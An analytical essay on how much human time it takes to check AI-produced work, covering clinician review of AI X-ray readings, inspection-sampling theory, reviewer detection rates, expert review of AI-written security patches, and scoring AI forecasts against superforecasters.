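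Huang and colleagues also apply the model to one clinician's chest X-ray readings from Collab-CXR, a dataset of 324 patients and 33 clinicians. The clinicians read cases with and without the AI's predictions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. A reading counted as a success if it matched the experts' labels on all 14 conditions. On 38 cases, the clinician succeeded 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the AI, and the AI alone succeeded 36.8% of the time. From these rates and the recorded times, Huang and colleagues estimate that the clinician took about 62% as long to check the AI as to read the X-ray unaided, and caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors. Under the model, this clinician should work by hand.

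This conclusion is plausible, since a check that slow and weak isn't worth the time, but the evidence is very thin. With 38 cases, the success rates correspond to 17, 14 and 15 correct readings, so the inferred detection rate depends on one additional correct reading. The clinician also took longer with the AI than without it, and AI assistance looks faster only after Huang and colleagues subtract an estimate of the time spent entering data. They also excluded the cases in which the clinician overrode a correct AI reading, which their model can't represent. They present the exercise as a way to turn data into parameters and say that it doesn't validate the model's causal claims.

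### Checking a sample

A team that receives 200 AI-written patches a month could also check 20 of them and accept the rest. Factories face the same choice when parts arrive from a supplier. The statistician W. Edwards Deming argued in *Out of the Crisis* that, under certain conditions, a factory should inspect either every part or none.

Deming's rule, as SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it, compares the cost of inspecting one part, k1, with the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one, k2. If the fraction of bad parts is above k1/k2, the factory should inspect every part, and if it is below, the factory should inspect none. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spends $0.30 testing each circuit, and a bad circuit costs $30 to repair later, so the break-even fraction is 1%. The company tested every circuit, but only 0.015% were bad,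 so it was wasting nearly 30 cents on each. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. One transaction in a thousand contained a mistake, which is twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked them all.

Checking either everything or nothing gives the lowest total hours, because the total changes in a straight line with the share checked. For the ten-hour task with an L of 100 hours, the total for a hundred outputs is 580 hours if the team checks all of them, 1,290 if it checks half and 2,000 if it checks none. Deming's rule is the lower limit from the three-option comparison when the check is perfect. His k1 is V, and his k2 is L − P, the extra hours from finding the fault late. With an imperfect check, a team should check everything when the AI's failure rate is above V/(d(L − P)), which is about 2.5%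 in this example.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives some evidence that AI reviewers behave this way. In its experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI drafts against companies' financial statements. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. When the stated error rate was 5%, so that the expected loss of time was almost the same either way, it checked every line in 54% of reviews. At rates of 10% and above, it always did. The experiment tested only one model and gives no direct evidence about people, but it shows that the time values in the instructions can change how much an AI reviewer checks.

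Deming's rule depends on conditions that safety work often doesn't meet. It assumes that a final test exposes every bad part before the product leaves the factory. An insecure patch has no such test, and its flaw may surface only when an attacker uses it. The rule also assumes a stable failure rate. Papadakis, an engineer who compared the rule with manufacturing practice in 1985, stresses that it holds only if the factory monitors the process continuously and no batches come from a period when the process was out of control. For AI work, a new model version, a change to the instructions or an unfamiliar kind of task can each make the old failure rate useless.

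The rule also treats all items as alike, and an average can mislead. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, describes a model that scored 0.927 for accuracy across all the tasks tested but only 0.319 on reconciling accounts. A team with a break-even failure rate of 10% that relied on the average would stop checking and accept reconciliations that were mostly wrong. The team needs a separate failure rate for each kind of task.

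When a team can tell which outputs are riskier, checking only those is better than checking all or none. *The Checking Problem* has people inspect only the outputs where the model's confidence is below a threshold. It sets the threshold on half of the cases and tests on the other half whether the remaining errors stay within 1%. Setting the threshold with knowledge of all the errors would understate how much checking is needed, because no reviewer has that knowledge in advance.

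A team can use a random sample to judge whether it is safe to stop checking everything, though not to do this sorting. SPC for Excel points out that even Deming's "no inspection" includes enough inspection to know that the process hasn't changed. The sample has to be large enough to detect a failure rate near the break-even point. With an L of 100 hours, a team would need about 134 checks in a row without finding a fault to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 2.5%. That takes 268 hours, which is feasible for a team with thousands of similar tasks. With an L of 1,000 hours, the break-even rate is about 0.22%, and the team would need nearly 1,500 clean checks, or about 3,000 hours. Few safety teams have that many similar tasks, so when errors do this much harm, they can rarely gather enough evidence to justify checking only a sample.

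Sampling does even less to protect a particular batch. Baudin calculates this for a supplier with three defects in a million delivered parts. A new delivery of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects before inspection, and raising that to 99.9% requires inspecting 760 of them. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* says more generally that a company can be sure every item meets the standard only by inspecting every item. Even then, the inspector must catch every defect. With d at 0.9, a team that checks everything still accepts one in ten of the faulty outputs.

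Baudin's advice on suppliers transfers well to AI models. A factory should inspect everything from a new or untrusted supplier until quality improves, and accept a trusted supplier's parts without inspection. If a delivery from a nearly perfect supplier then contains even one defect, the factory should return to full inspection until someone has found the cause. For a safety team, checking a sample is enough when a single error does limited harm, the tasks are alike, the model and instructions haven't changed, and a long record of full checks puts the failure rate below break-even.

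### Measuring the detection rate

Few teams know their detection rate, even though it affects the result this much. A log of rejected outputs records the errors reviewers caught but not the ones they missed.

One way to estimate d is to put realistic faults into some outputs known to be sound, mix all of these outputs unmarked into the reviewers' ordinary work, and measure the share of the altered outputs that the reviewers reject. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends naming in advance the classes of error that the reviewers must catch, using new cases for which someone independent has already established the right answer, and counting false alarms as well as misses.

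The score has to include false alarms because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. A standard measure of sensitivity converts the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to positions on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors while rejecting 5% of sound outputs scores 1.645, and one who catches 90% at the same false-alarm rate scores 2.926. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the score has a standard error of about 0.25, so a test of this size is easily large enough to tell these two reviewers apart, but not two whose detection rates differ by a few percentage points.

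That imprecision also makes the decision less certain. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate probably lies between 83% and 94%, and the upper limit on L for the ten-hour task lies between about 180 and 550 hours. If they catch 18 of 20, the limit could be from 110 to about 1,100 hours. A small test can therefore be enough to identify a bad check, but not to show that a check is good enough for high-stakes work.

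Tests with planted errors also measure detection of only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates the problem with a simulation of SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, in which AI flags likely payment errors for people to review. When the AI caught 60% of the errors of the types it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the accuracy target, and when it caught all of them, 21 did. Adding ordinary human review of unflagged cases raised these numbers to 25 and 27. A planted-error test that used only the detectable types would have shown a 100% detection rate in the second case, even though the AI missed every error of the other types.

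The simulation also separates catching an error from fixing it. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions again reached the target with AI flags alone. The three-option formula assumes that every caught error is fixed, which takes P hours. If a check notices 80% of errors and people fix 80% of those, d should be 0.64.

Another way to measure d is to have two people review the same outputs independently and compare what they find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose two engineers each review the same 150 AI-written patches, and a third person confirms that the faults they report are real. The first engineer finds 24 faulty patches, the second finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. The second found 16 of the first one's 24, so her detection rate is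 about 67%. The first found 16 of the second one's 20, so his is 80%. If he found 24 faulty patches at a rate of 80%, there must be about 30 in total. Together they found 28, so about two remain undiscovered.

This method uses the AI's real errors, so nobody has to invent any. It also gives an estimate of p, since 30 faulty patches out of 150 means a success rate of 80%. It requires a second review of every patch, which takes 300 hours here if each review takes two hours. If the team kept both reviewers permanently, V would double to four hours and together they would catch about 93% of faults. The upper limit on L would then be 310 hours, compared with 160 for the first engineer alone.

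The calculation relies on the two reviewers missing errors independently, but they seldom do, because some errors are harder for everyone to find. Suppose another ten patches contain a subtle flaw that neither reviewer would recognise. The pair has then found only 70% of the 40 faulty patches, but their lists don't change, so the method still gives 93%. Planted errors are also unlikely to include such flaws unless the person planting them knows something the reviewers don't.

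## What does it cost to check a security patch?

The security patch has the best evidence on cost of the three example tasks. Researchers have run automatic tests on thousands of AI-written fixes, and people have then read some of those that passed.

When an engineer fixes a vulnerability by hand, P consists of reproducing the fault, finding its cause, writing the change, and adding tests that would catch the fault if it returned. For a finished patch, V consists of confirming that the fault is gone, running the program's existing tests, reading the change to see whether it removes the cause and what else it affects, and deciding whether to release it. Some of this work needs a maintainer, the person responsible for a program's code.

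| Checking step | What machines can do | What needs a maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the fault is gone | Rerun the attack and thousands of variations on it | Decide what counts as the fault when nothing crashes |
| Run the existing tests | All of it | Work out whether a failure is the patch's fault or the test's |
| Read the change | Point out suspicious lines | Judge the cause, the side effects and the fit with the rest of the program |
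| Decide on release | Build the new version | Weigh the risk and answer for it |

The review of patches to Linux, the open-source operating system, gives an idea of how people and automated tools divide the work. *Learning From Developers* (2026) analysed ten years of replies to proposed patches and found that people wrote 92.7% of the feedback and automated tools wrote 7.3%. Comments on design made up 40% of the total, compared with 11.8% for style and 8.2% for security. These figures don't measure the hours spent on review, and they probably understate what the tools contribute, because a tool that stops a bad patch before anyone posts it leaves no comment. However, tests can't answer the design questions that make up much of the discussion.

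### Patches that stop the attack and are still wrong

The largest trial of automated patching so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find and fix vulnerabilities with no human help. In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on open-source programs, most of which contained vulnerabilities planted by the organisers. The systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, according to *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from ARPA-H, a health research agency that helped run the contest.

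These patches were cheap to produce. DARPA reports an average cost of about $152 per competition task, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives an average of 45 minutes to patch. The $152 is an average over all successful tasks, which include proving that a bug exists and judging an automated bug report as well as patching. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 vulnerabilities they patched. That overstates the cost of a patch, because several teams patched the same flaws and much of the money was spent on finding them. Neither figure includes the cost of people's time to read the patches.

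In *SoK*, a study of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran two ordinary patching agents on the 63 vulnerabilities and gave each agent the input that triggers the fault and the resulting crash report. A patch had to build, stop the attack and pass the program's functional tests. Two security experts then read the patches that met all three conditions and judged whether they were correct.

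| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every automatic check | 53 | 57 |
| Of these, wrong on expert review | 20 (38%) | 26 (46%) |
| Cost of running the model | $120 | $222 |
| Expert time | One person-week | One person-week |

At 40 hours per person-week and $100 per hour, expert review of Claude Code's patches cost 33 times as much as running the model, and review of MultiRetrieval's patches cost 18 times as much. The review took 42 to 45 minutes per result. The counts appear to be per vulnerability, and the experts may have read several patches for some of them, so the time per patch could be lower. But the organisers had planted and documented the flaws, and a maintainer without that documentation might need longer. Both agents used models that are now more than a year old.

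The experts found that some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by capping the number of times a loop could run when the loop should have ended by itself. A patch to an image library stopped the crash but made the colours at the edges of pictures wrong. Another patch, to a program that unpacks archives, was meant to fix a flaw much like the one in the file-name example. It rewrote the links inside the archive as full paths, when it should only have checked that they didn't point somewhere forbidden. The patch blocked the attack and passed the tests, but it made the program unpack harmless archives incorrectly.

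The contest systems did better than these two agents, though Zhang and colleagues still put the share of wrong patches at 16% to 21% for leading systems with high accuracy, including 16% for Atlantis, the winner. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the team's own account, reports that 48 patches were submitted, 42 passed internal tests and 31 were correct, so about a quarter of those that passed were wrong. The two sources presumably count submissions differently. The more accurate systems tended to try each patch against several attacks, or to test the patched program with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watches for crashes.

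In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of extra checking is worth, with newer models. Their 213 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, chosen so that the cause is not where the program crashes. They tested each patch against the original attack, then against related attacks that two fuzzers had found in ten minutes each. Finally, they compared the program's behaviour on harmless inputs and ran its unit tests.

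| Agent | Stops the original attack | Also stops the related attacks | Also preserves normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |

The table gives a rough detection rate for fuzzing. Codex's patches stopped the original attack in 97.2% of tasks and were correct in 59.2%, so faulty patches passed the simplest check in 38% of tasks. Fuzzing with related attacks caught 41% of these (15.5% of all tasks). The same calculation gives 42% to 54% for the other three agents. Fuzzing takes about twenty minutes of computing and hardly any human time, so a team should always do it, but at least a quarter of the patches that pass are still wrong.

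The comparison of normal behaviour caught the rest, but a maintainer who needs a patch can't repeat it. Shen and colleagues compared each patched program with a version they had already fixed correctly by hand, and the maintainer doesn't have that version.

One of their examples shows what a human reader would have to notice. In mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language, a wrong constant made the compiler pack the arguments badly for calls with a certain number of them, which could crash the program at the next stage. The developers corrected the compiler. The AI agent added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped the reported attack but left similar operations open to it. The compiler still packed the arguments badly, so some inputs that had never crashed the program passed the new check and went on producing wrong answers. A reader who looked only at the changed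 lines would see a sensible safety check. To reject the patch, she would have to ask why the data was malformed, which means repeating the search for the cause, often the hardest part of P.

These tasks are harder than average by design, so the share of wrong patches may be lower on everyday flaws. Shen and colleagues also found a bias in the other direction. On an older benchmark built from public vulnerabilities, about 25% of the agents' patches closely matched the fix that developers had published years before, so success rates on old flaws will overstate how well agents patch flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

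Google automates as much of the checking as it can before people review a patch. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes an agent that uses fuzzers, other program-analysis tools and a second model that compares the code before and after the change. Human researchers review every patch that passes these checks before sending it to the project. SecurityBrief UK describes the same sequence. In six months, projects accepted 72 of these fixes, some in programs as large as 4.5 million lines. Google hasn't said how many patches its researchers rejected or how long they spent on each, so the 72 fixes don't show how much checking each accepted patch required. The project's own maintainers also had to review and accept each patch after Google's staff had approved it.

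Other figures for maintainers' time are scarce. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites usage data from more than 10,000 developers, in which the time spent reviewing each proposed change was 91% higher in teams that had adopted AI heavily. The changes may also have become larger, and such teams may differ in other ways, but the figure is a warning against using review times from before AI for V. (The load this puts on a whole firm's reviewers is a separate problem.)

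### What maintainers accept, and what tests wrongly reject

A patch that passes its tests may still not be good enough to release. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two standards using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects that grades each AI-written solution by running tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written solutions as they would in their normal work, without telling them which changes came from an AI.

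After adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that had passed the tests. To measure that inconsistency, METR also gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted in the past, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% scored 50%.

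Reviewers rejected some solutions for untidy code or for ignoring the project's conventions, which matter less in a security patch than an unfixed vulnerability. Others didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The reviewers had no automatic checks to run, and each model had one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would have had. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may well do better.

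The difference between the two standards matters a lot when estimating p. METR also estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing tests and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. A team that takes p from a test score and V from a maintainer's full review is mixing the two standards, and will expect far more usable patches than it gets.

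A rejected patch can still save work if repairing it takes less time than writing a new one. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers read 15 AI-written changes to two large open-source projects and found none that a maintainer could have accepted unaltered. They estimated that the changes needed an average of 42 minutes of repair. The four that had passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours that such tasks had taken the original maintainers. METR calls these estimates very rough. Whoever checks patches will often repair them too, so any estimate of the work involved has to include repair time.

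Tests also reject correct fixes. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, as the research group Epoch AI describes on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even though people had already screened it to remove such tests. METR's maintainers found this fault in only one of 27 problems when they reviewed some failed solutions. The true rate probably lies between the two, because OpenAI picked problems where faulty tests were most likely to turn up and METR didn't choose its solutions at random.

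OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so working solutions fail. Others check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. Automated agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, while software engineers, five per task, identified 249. The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

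The cause OpenAI gives applies to any team's tests. Developers usually write a test to confirm one particular change, and it can be too strict for another change that solves the same problem. A correct patch for the file-name flaw might fail an old test that loads a file in a way the patch forbids. The maintainer then has to work out whether the patch or the test is wrong, and the time this takes is part of V. If she trusts the test and throws the patch away, p is lower.

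Running a test suite takes little effort. It catches some faults and raises some false alarms, and a team can measure both rates, for instance by planting errors. It can't replace reading the change. The most useful test for a security patch is the attack it is meant to stop, but passing that test shows only that this particular attack no longer works.

### Timing the work

None of this evidence includes a measured ratio of V to P. METR came close by asking its maintainers how long each review took and how long they would need to write a proper solution from scratch, but it didn't report their answers. Both answers would also have been the maintainers' own estimates, and METR has other evidence that such estimates can be badly wrong.

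Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks of an hour or two from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Domenic, one of the participants, worked on jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript.

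Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, though the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, recounts that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. Their estimates were therefore off by at least 19 points, in the direction that makes delegation look good. They made this error even though they had years of experience with the code and had just done the work, which are about the best conditions for estimating time from memory.

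A follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR calls the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. The tasks that AI speeds up most were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured.

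Self-reported time savings from the same period are much larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported that AI made them three times as fast, which would mean 67% less time. The survey and the trial covered different people, and the trial is biased towards small effects, so self-deception does not explain the whole gap between 67% and 18%. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains, including that its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group.

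A moderate error in estimating review time can change the decision to delegate. For the ten-hour patch with half an hour of briefing, six hours of review and an 80% success rate, delegation saves 1.5 hours on average. If the review takes 7.5 hours, delegation saves nothing, so a maintainer who underestimates her reviewing time by a fifth would wrongly think she had saved time.

V is the easier of the two to measure because the review actually takes place and can be timed. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) separates the time a change spends in review, including waiting, from the time reviewers spend actively looking at it in their review tool. Only the active time counts towards V, plus any time reviewers spend running the program elsewhere. Elapsed time can be very different. Shen and colleagues cite a finding that software vendors took 52 days on average to fix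 a reported vulnerability in 2021, but this is a poor guide to the hours anyone worked on it. METR's follow-up had the same problem when developers started an agent, turned to an unrelated task, and then couldn't say how long the first task had taken.

P is harder to measure, because people rarely redo by hand a task that AI has already done. A team can randomly assign some patches to people working without AI, as METR did, or use timesheets from before it adopted AI, but both methods have limits. Even with 246 tasks, METR's confidence interval was 37 percentage points wide, and a team that writes twenty patches a quarter will learn much less. As people lose the habit of working without AI, they may also get slower at it, or refuse to do it as many of METR's developers did. The team would do best to time P now, on a few dozen patches of different kinds, and to record who wrote each one. It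 can then time V on every patch.

### Two estimates

Until a team has such records, it has to estimate. The table gives estimated hours for two patches. The small one adds a missing length check to a program that reads image files. The program crashes without the check, and it has thorough tests. The other patch changes authentication code, which decides who may log in and what they may do once logged in.

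| Step | Small, well-tested fix | Change to authentication code |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
| Find the cause | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Write the change | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
| Write tests | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Production cost (P) | 3 hours | 16 hours |
| Confirm that the fault is gone | 5 minutes | 3 hours |
| Run the existing tests and read the results | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
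| Read the change | 25 minutes | 8 hours (two people) |
| Decide on release | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| Verification cost (V) | 45 minutes | 14 hours |
| Verification ratio (V/P) | 0.25 | 0.88 |

The 45 minutes for checking the small fix matches the expert time per result in Zhang and colleagues' study. The three hours for producing it are less certain. If a maintainer who knew the code well needed only 1.3 hours, the average in METR's 2025 sample, the ratio would be 0.58. Very small fixes can have high ratios because even a change of a few lines takes a while to understand. For the authentication change, using one careful reader instead of two would lower the ratio to 0.63.

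The two patches differ most in how easily a machine can detect a failure. A missing length check makes the program crash, so a fuzzer can try thousands of inputs and detect each crash automatically. Authentication code that lets in the wrong person doesn't crash, and the result looks like any other successful login. Before a machine can test for this, a person has to list who should be refused and when, including cases such as an expired password reset, a deleted account or two simultaneous logins. Most of the evidence above concerns crashes and similar visible failures, so the detection rates from fuzzing don't carry over to authentication. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) notes that even human-written security fixes often need specialised validation, and that researchers don't yet know whether AI-written ones are reviewed as rigorously.

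The existing tests help less with authentication for a similar reason. Developers mostly write tests for what users should be able to do, so a patch that accidentally lets everybody in could pass them all. Authentication code also connects to much of the rest of a program, and the reader has to look at every place that relies on it, which can take far longer than reading the patch. The estimate includes a second reader because a missed error would do much more harm. The difference in ratio therefore comes partly from choosing a stricter standard of checking, which a team could lower at its own risk.

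A colleague's patch would also need review, which narrows the difference somewhat. Suppose the AI gets 60% of patches right, about what the best agents achieved on Shen and colleagues' tasks, and human-written patches take as long to review as AI-written ones. Briefing takes 15 minutes for the small fix and an hour for the authentication change. Writing and reviewing the small fix by hand takes 3.75 hours, while delegating it takes 2.5 on average, a third less. For the authentication change, delegating reduces the average time from 30 hours to 27, a tenth less, not counting the harm from errors that reviewers miss. If the AI's version of the authentication change took 21% longer to review than a colleague's, delegating it would save no time.

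## What does it cost to check a forecast?

A maintainer can test a patch by attacking the program as soon as the patch exists, but the research group may have to wait until January 2029 to learn whether some company has trained a leading AI model with no human researcher taking part. V does not include this wait, which is called the outcome delay: the time before events show whether an output was right.

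The group can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome and scoring the forecast, redoing the research, or judging the forecaster by its record on other questions. The table shows roughly how much work each method would take for the 2028 forecast, assuming that a skilled person would need 40 hours to produce it without AI and that scoring one question takes 15 minutes.

| Way of checking | Human hours (V) | V/P | Wait | What the group learns |
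|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and score | 0.25 | 0.006 | About two years | Whether the event happened |
| Redo the research | 40 | 1 | A week | Whether a second forecaster agrees |
| Judge the record | 100 for 400 questions, shared by every forecast that relies on them | 0.125 if 20 forecasts share them, 0.0025 if 1,000 do | Months, unless the record already exists | How accurate the forecaster usually is |

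Waiting to see whether a forecast comes true takes very little work compared with making the forecast, so a list sorted by V/P would put forecasts near the top. But a group that has to act in 2027 can't use a check that happens in 2029.

Redoing the research gives an answer in time, but it takes nearly as much time and money as producing the forecast. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. A forecast from expert humans can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, while the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. The group can save time by reading only the AI's reasoning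 and sources, which will expose a misread document or a wrong sum but probably not a consideration the AI never looked into.

Redoing the work also gives the group only a second opinion. If the AI gives 7% and the group's own analyst arrives at 15% after a week, the group can't run a test to find out who is closer, as it usually could with a patch.

### Scoring one forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, define it as the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For a forecast of 10%:

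- if the event doesn't happen, the score is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01;
- if the event happens, the score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

The arithmetic takes seconds, and looking up the outcome takes minutes if the question was precise. For the 2028 forecast, somebody has to decide beforehand whether a researcher who only sets the goal is "taking part". Some outcomes are hard to establish. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes it gave a 7% chance, partly because the country doesn't routinely count colds, so even a real halving would be hard to demonstrate.

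A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Suppose one forecaster gives the 2028 event 10% and another gives it 30%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.09. But the first gave that result a 90% chance and the second 70%, so the evidence favours the first by only nine to seven. If the event does happen, the evidence favours the second by three to one, which still leaves plenty of doubt and doesn't show that 10% was wrong.

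The success probability p and the detection rate d in the earlier formulas require that an output either meets the standard or doesn't. For forecasts, that standard has to describe average performance, such as scoring at least as well as expert forecasters on questions of the same kind.

### How long the record has to be

Suppose an event really has a 50% chance, and one forecaster says 50% while another says 60%. If the event happens, the second forecaster gets the better score, 0.16 against 0.25. If it doesn't, she gets the worse one, 0.36 against 0.25. Her score is worse by 0.01 on average, but the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times as large.

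To separate an average gap g from zero at the usual 95% level, when the paired differences have a standard deviation s, a team needs about

n = (1.96 × s / g)²

independent questions. With g at 0.01 and s at 0.1, n is about 384. Even that is optimistic. The measured gap will itself vary, so with 384 questions a team would detect a true gap of 0.01 only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the team needs about 785.

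Related questions add less information than independent ones. An unexpected election result can decide dozens of questions about the next year's laws and budgets. If questions come in groups of ten, and the score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.2, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 384 to almost 1,100. Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster can exploit these links. Before the 2024 US election, a forecaster could have assumed that one party would win and based every answer about 2025 on that. It would have failed badly half the time, but it had a better chance of finishing first than a forecaster who reported honest probabilities. When many systems compete, the top one may therefore be overconfident and lucky.

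A forecaster's track record takes much longer to build than to use. Four hundred questions at 15 minutes each take 100 hours, but everyone who uses the same forecaster can rely on the results, and when an outside organisation publishes them, the group only has to read them. The group is then trusting a system rather than one output, and the record is evidence about that particular system. As with measured failure rates, a new model version makes the old record weaker evidence, and building a new one takes time. On ForecastBench, one of the two main public comparisons, a system can't appear on the main leaderboard until 50 days after submission.

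### AI forecasters against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Its "market" questions come from prediction platforms, and its "dataset" questions come from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. According to Epoch AI, scores are adjusted for difficulty and run from 0 to 100%, and an uninformed guess scores 50%.

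*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the institute in July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large would turn up 41% of the time between equally accurate forecasters. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The tests did not detect a difference, but this doesn't show that none exists. The institute also warns that its human forecasts date from 2024 and that the statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

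Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, has disputed the comparison. Its April 2026 article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, gives the superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions, against 0.059 for the best AI at that time. It also notes that four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved. That leaderboard requires only 225 resolved dataset questions. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a sample of that size can't distinguish gaps below about 0.013 from chance, so reversals are unsurprising. However, the Forecasting Research Institute says its stability analysis found the early results robust.

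Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* responds to the July announcement by objecting that many market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* relays another objection, that new systems arrive every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

The strongest doubt about the market questions is that, as Paleka and colleagues point out, an AI system that finds the current market price can repeat it and score about as well as the crowd. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they had been given. After allowing for the number of tests, none beat the price, and 442 did worse. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecaster median, so they may score about the same on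 these questions mostly because both stay near a good price. The research group has no such price for its 2028 question unless many informed people are betting on it.

The forecasting platform Metaculus removes much of this problem in its FutureEval tournaments by hiding its professional forecasters' predictions from the bots. A team of the ten best bots competes against a team of ten professionals. The score for a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome, so 0 is a tie. The scores below come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the last column is calculated from them.

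| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | How much more probability the professionals gave to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

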